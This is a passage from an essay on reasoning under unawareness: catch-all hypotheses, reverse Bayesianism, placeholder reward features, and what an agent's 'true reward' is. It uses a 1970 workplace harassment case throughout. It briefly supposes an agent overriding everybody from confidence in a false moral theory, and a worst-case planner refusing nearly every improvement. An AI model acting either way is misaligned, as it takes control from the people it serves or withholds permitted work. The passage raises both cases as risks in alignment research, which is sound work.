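The British statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, in a discussion published in 1962. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints it. Probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and Barnard denied that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain some data.

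The obvious repair is to add one more hypothesis, that something not on the list is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this the catch-all in 1970. It completes the list, but using Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all were true.

Suppose an employer wants to know why 8 of the 20 women under one supervisor resigned in a year. Poor pay and inconvenient hours each start with a probability of 45%, which leaves 10% for the catch-all. Eight resignations would have a probability of 4% if pay were the cause and 1% if hours were. The result then depends heavily on the missing number:

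| Probability of eight resignations under the catch-all | Pay | Hours | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 1% | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 69% |

In principle, the missing number is an average over every explanation K that nobody has conceived:

P(evidence | catch-all) = Σ P(K | catch-all) × P(evidence | K)

To calculate it, the employer would need the very list whose absence made the catch-all necessary.

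Pay is four times as probable as hours in every row. Shimony and the philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that scientists should compare the hypotheses they have and leave the catch-all out of the calculation, as de Canson recounts in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Shimony treated each investigation as self-contained, with probabilities that add up to 1 within it. This approach suits a physicist choosing between two theories. It is less useful to an employer deciding whether to look for a further explanation, because the employer has much more reason to look if the catch-all's probability is 69% than if it is 4%.

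De Canson argues that the catch-all is less mysterious than its critics suppose. Someone given a wrapped book might consider only novels and poetry. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, they can infer that the book is probably something else without having any idea what. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false has evidence against the current ones. Ordinary hypotheses can also be obscure. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand these no better than "something else".

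In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make full sense of a catch-all ("something else"), because it is whatever remains of the set of all possibilities, and nobody has access to that set. They grant that people can give it some probability but are not convinced that rationality requires this, and they prefer a model that leaves the question open.

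De Canson's examples show that evidence can bear on an unknown hypothesis. But in each example, the evidence comes from knowing something about the source of the surprise, such as the giver's taste. The employer would need similar knowledge about what makes women leave.

### When a new possibility appears

In ordinary Bayesian learning, when evidence rules out a possibility, its probability passes to the others in proportion to what they already had. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe the opposite process, in which a person discovers a new possibility and has to shift some probability to it.

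Karni and Vierø define a state as a full specification of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If a person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change the person's preference between two options that differ only in the old states. The ratios between the probabilities of the old states therefore stay the same.

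For example, an employer who knows of three reasons for a resignation might discover a fourth:

| Reason for leaving | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50% | 30% |
| Hours | 30% | 18% |
| Illness | 20% | 12% |
| Treatment by the supervisor | – | 40% |

The old reasons keep their ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. If later evidence ruled out the supervisor, Bayes' rule would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%, which is why the process is Bayesianism in reverse.

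The theory doesn't determine the 40%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it doesn't determine anyone's prior. That is fair, but the employer still can't use the theory to decide how much weight to give a new possibility, only how to adjust the weights of the old ones afterwards.

The same rule covers events that people had conceived of but thought impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but gave zero probability to a connection between them. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so Karni and Vierø treat discovering such a connection like discovering a new possibility.

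### When the old ratios should change

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two examples that look alike but need different treatment. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant she knows of, she also assigns 50% probability to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant.

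If every old ratio had to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" would have to remain equally probable, so the other tenant would have zero probability. A sensible guest might instead assign 40% to the landlord, 40% to Bob and 20% to the other tenant. This keeps the ratio between Bob and the landlord but raises the probability that a tenant is singing to 60%.

In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Your probability for heads should stay at 50%, and the other 50% should now be split between the lion and Stonehenge, perhaps as 40% and 10%. Here the ratio between heads and tails stays the same, while the ratio between heads and the lion changes.

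Both people started with the same pattern of probabilities, so a rule that uses only those probabilities can't give the right answer in both cases. Mahtani explains the difference by people's attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time guest in what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised by another tenant, while an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. Mahtani allows that radically new concepts may be an exception. Sexual harassment was perhaps a borderline case, because many women would have recognised the description at once if anyone had offered it.

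Workplace records can require yet another change. Suppose an employer classes 60% of resignations as due to pay and 40% as personal, then learns that harassment caused 20% of the total. Keeping the old ratio of pay to personal reasons gives 48% for pay, 32% for personal reasons and 20% for harassment. But if clerks had filed the harassment cases under "personal", as the unemployment service did with Wood's, the right figures are 60% for pay, 20% for personal reasons and 20% for harassment, and the ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3.

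Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities can change whenever a new possibility is relevant to them. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You might have given 70% to an affair and 20% to a warm friendship before the suggestion, and 40% and 50% after it. Insisting on the original ratio of 7 to 2 would be odd.

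A defender could reply that "they are having an affair" means something different once the party is a possibility, so the ratios before and after compare different propositions. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would save the rule but leave it with little content. Another defence splits the change into a growth in awareness, which preserves the ratios, and a separate learning step, which alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the learning step would not be based on any evidence.

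Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two steps, but different ones. The person first works out how the new possibility fits among the old ones, and only then extends their probabilities to it. On this view, Mahtani's examples differ at the first step, before reverse Bayesianism applies. This seems right about the shower and the coin, though someone still has to work out how the new possibility fits. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, tested whether the standard arguments for Bayesian updating could determine which rule to follow when awareness grows, and found that arguments that agree about how to respond to new evidence support different rules for new awareness.

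The dispute matters in practice when an agent gains a feature. If the scheduling agent had attributed Korbel's sick days to late finishes, and an engineer then added a feature for who was in charge, keeping the old ratios would preserve that mistake. The agent would do better to keep its original records and reinterpret them with the longer list of features.

### Choosing while aware of unawareness

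In the 2010 model, people never expect another discovery, however many they have already made. Karni and Vierø (2014) correct this in *Awareness of Unawareness* by adding a consequence that means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown thing, many, or none.

One example is a choice between two medicines. Doctors have used the first for years. The second is new and works better in trials, but it may have side effects that nobody has imagined. Each medicine can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", so there are nine combined states. Only the four in which neither medicine leads to "none of the above" can be fully described.

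With some invented numbers, let success be worth 10 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and holds no surprises. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and has a 10% chance of something unimagined, worth u:

old medicine = 0.6 × 10 = 6

new medicine = 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × u = 7 + 0.1u

A patient who takes the old medicine must value the unknown, u, at −10 or less. If the same patient would bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed, the two choices together show that they are allowing for something they can't describe. Karni and Vierø call u the utility of the unknown. It is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who is excited by it.

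The model lets a bet offer "something unforeseen" as a prize only in states where a discovery occurs, because nobody can promise that prize in a state where nothing unforeseen happens.

A discovery can also change how much a person thinks remains unknown. Mapping each new region of the Earth left less to explore, but discovering the structure of DNA raised more questions than it settled. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to possibilities they can describe and 10% to the rest, and then discovers a new one. If they think just as much remains unknown as before, they might end up with 70% on the old possibilities, 20% on the new one and still 10% on the rest. An employer who learned about harassment in 1975 could reasonably have raised the 10%, because people who had missed this problem at work might be missing others.

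Karni and Vierø point out that the model also fits people who have forgotten something they know. Alice could allow for the possibility that she left out a familiar danger, even if she doesn't remember that it was lava.

The value u records how somebody feels about the unknown, which helps predict their choices. But a designer needs to know what the unknown is likely to be worth to the people it affects, and those feelings may not reflect that. For example, if one patient fears a medicine and another is excited about it, they can't both be right.

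### A placeholder in the reward

An agent could have a feature meaning "this act involves something important that nobody has yet conceived". Call it ψ, equal to 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise, with a weight v:

expected reward = known reward + P(ψ = 1) × E[v]

The agent can't observe ψ, but it can still calculate with it, much as Maskin and Tirole's parties can write a contract around payoffs they foresee without being able to describe the events that would produce them. Suppose a new act is worth 4 on known grounds and has a 10% chance of involving the placeholder, which is equally likely to add 50 or subtract 50. The expected reward is

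4 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50) = 4

An agent that can only act or refuse therefore behaves as if the placeholder weren't there. Nonparametric priors have the same weakness when a new feature is as likely to be good as bad.

The placeholder matters if the agent can learn more before it acts. Let waiting cost 1 and reveal whether ψ applies and which way it counts:

| What is true of the act | Probability | Act at once | Wait, then decide |
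|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unconceived | 90% | 4 | 3 |
| An unconceived benefit | 5% | 54 | 53 |
| An unconceived harm | 5% | −46 | −1 |
| Average | | 4 | 5.3 |

All of the gain comes from the third row, where the agent learns of the harm and refuses. Waiting saves 46 points 5% of the time, or 2.3 on average, which is more than the points lost to the delay.

The odds of harm and benefit affect both options:

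| Chance that the placeholder is a harm | Act at once | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 100% | −1 | 2.6 |

At 20%, the agent narrowly prefers to act at once, because it would rarely learn of a reason to stop. Above 90%, acting at once has a negative value, so an agent that couldn't learn anything would refuse to act.

If waiting reveals nothing, an agent facing even odds earns 3 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it acts. If there is some chance q that waiting reveals the answer, waiting is worth 3 + 2.3q, which is better than acting at once only when q is above about 43%. This is the hard condition to meet, because somebody has to conceive of the consideration during the wait, or at least notice that something is wrong. In 1970, a month's delay would probably have revealed nothing by itself, and waiting five years at 1 point a month would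 have lost 60 points.

An employer could raise q by instead using the time to try a new roster for a week and then talk privately with the women on it. If something were badly wrong with the roster, this might have a 60% chance of showing that there was a problem. The agent could then drop the roster even if nobody had named the problem.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post, discusses the risk of committing to a plan too early. Someone who does so has had less time to think, and is more likely to discover afterwards a consideration that would have changed the plan. Waiting can't help an agent that has already given up the ability to change course. The post focuses on advanced AI systems that make strategic commitments without having conceived of, for instance, another party's idea of fairness.

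### The act that is already under way

Calling the act "new" makes it natural to apply the placeholder only to changes, not to existing practice. In 1970 this would have been a mistake, because the harm nobody had conceived of came from rosters the employer already used.

Suppose the existing roster is worth 4 on known grounds, has the same 10% chance of involving the placeholder, and could give way to another worth 3. Investigating costs 1 and would reveal the answer. The employer then keeps the existing roster unless it turns out to be harmful:

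0.9 × 4 + 0.05 × 54 + 0.05 × 3 − 1 = 5.45

This is better than carrying on without looking, which is worth 4. So if a familiar practice and a new one are equally likely to hide something, the case for investigating each is equally strong. Familiarity is good evidence against harms that people would have noticed, but poor evidence against a harm they have experienced for years without having a name for it.

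Attaching a placeholder to every option would not change how a worst-case planner ranks them. Any option, including doing nothing, could turn out to be 50 points worse than it looks, so the placeholder would lower every minimum equally. If the designer exempted existing practice, the planner would refuse nearly every improvement.

### Where the numbers could come from

The 10%, the 50 and the even odds were all invented. Better figures might come from the record of wrongs that earlier societies failed to recognise. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that almost every society has committed some serious, large-scale wrong while most of its members thought they were behaving acceptably. Slavery is one example. Present societies are probably committing such wrongs too.

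Williams also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. A society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as overlooking some group that matters morally or misunderstanding what harms people, and it has to avoid all of them. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one serious error would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

These arguments concern whole societies, but an agent needs a probability for each act. A society could be almost certain to contain an unrecognised wrong even though very few of its decisions involve one. If there were three such wrongs and each affected one decision in a hundred, the probability that a typical decision involves one would be about 3%. The record is also incomplete, because it contains only the wrongs that somebody eventually recognised.

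History suggests that considerations nobody has conceived are not equally likely to reveal harm and benefit, though it is less obvious than it seems which is more likely. People remember moral discoveries mainly as discoveries of harm, but societies have also learned that things they condemned, such as marriage between people of different races, were harmless or good. An agent that assumed every unconceived consideration was a harm would have resisted those changes.

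The record may be more informative about where to look. Enslaved people, and women at work in 1970, had little say in the concepts that their societies used to judge such things, which is Fricker's explanation of why some experiences stay obscure. An agent could therefore give the placeholder a higher probability when an act affects people with little influence, especially if their behaviour is hard to explain. With 2% for most rosters and 20% for one whose staff keep leaving good jobs, the value of investigating would be very different:

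| Chance of the placeholder | Average saving from learning of a harm | Gain after a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 3.6 |

De Canson's recipient does roughly this with the wrapped book, using knowledge of the source to estimate the chance of a surprise. But the designer has to choose these probabilities, and a manager who saw nothing wrong in 1970 would have had little reason to choose 20%.

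Williams recommends doing more research into moral questions and building institutions that can change quickly once somebody finds an error. Neither requires an exact probability, which is an advantage over the placeholder. Both are tasks for people, although an agent could help by keeping good records and remaining easy to correct.

### What the true reward is

Every calculation so far assumes that the unconceived consideration has some value and that the true reward includes it. Whether the true reward includes it depends on what makes a reward true.

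Inverse reward design defines the true reward as what the designer implicitly wants. If the manager of 1970 had no objection to harassment, even implicitly, then the true reward gave harassment no weight. A perfect inference from the manager's behaviour would have found a reward that ignored it, and this would have counted as correct. More data or a larger hypothesis space would only have confirmed the result.

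A defender of present preferences can say that the mistake was to consult only the manager. Korbel wanted to avoid a particular man, and Wood wanted a transfer. Those preferences existed in 1970, and a reward that gave them proper weight would have prevented much of the harm. People's actions also give evidence of their present preferences, and an agent that relies on those preferences can't easily replace people's wishes with its own theory of what is good for them. But people can adapt to a wrong, and someone who has come to regard harassment as part of the job may no longer have any preference that counts against it.

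Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. This account explains how people can be wrong about their own good using only facts about what they would want. It also fits Alice, who would have penalised lava if she had thought of it.

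We can be less certain that information would have changed the manager's mind. The judge who dismissed Barnes's case knew her allegations and still saw no discrimination. Perhaps being fully informed includes having the concept of sexual harassment and understanding what the experience is like. The manager might then have objected, or might have understood and still not cared. To infer preferences of this kind, an agent would also have to predict how people would respond to an idea that neither they nor the agent had conceived.

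The other two accounts assume less about what people already want. Ma and colleagues draw on work in cognitive science which holds that people construct preferences over time rather than retrieving them from a finished internal list. On a related view, an intention starts as a partial plan, which the person completes while carrying it out. For example, before the members of Farley's class compared their experiences, they probably had no settled preference about "sexual harassment" for an agent to find. They had distress, anger and several resignations, and by talking, they turned these into something more general.

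If people construct their preferences in this way, an agent shouldn't expect to find a complete true reward, and should help people work out what they want. But it is hard to tell from this account when the process has gone badly. Advertising, propaganda and a supervisor's insistence that a woman is oversensitive also shape what people come to want. Distinguishing those influences from Farley's class requires a standard, such as whether the participants could speak freely, and that standard can't simply be another preference that the same process produced.

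A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, has the simplest description of the case. The realist can say that harassment was wrong in 1970 and that Farley's class literally discovered this, or discovered how widespread it was. The realist can also easily make sense of Williams's suggestion that nearly everyone in a society might be mistaken at once. If the true reward were just what people wanted, a society that unanimously approved of a practice could not be wrong about it.

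One objection is that an agent can't observe moral facts. A realist can answer that people's considered judgements are evidence of those facts, as thermometer readings are evidence of temperature. But people who share a culture tend to share errors, like thermometers from one faulty batch, so a thousand judgements from managers in 1970 might have provided little more evidence than one. Testimony from people in a different position, such as the women on the rosters, would have added much more. Giving an agent this aim is also dangerous, because an agent that became confident in a false moral theory would have a reason to override everybody.

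These accounts give the same answer about lava, so researchers can ignore the question in the simpler experiments. They also give the same answer about much of what an employer should have done in 1970, because the women's reports were evidence under all four. They differ on what changed when the term "sexual harassment" appeared in 1975. If an agent defines the true reward as the manager's present preferences, its 1970 rosters were correct when it issued them and became mistakes only if the manager changed his mind.
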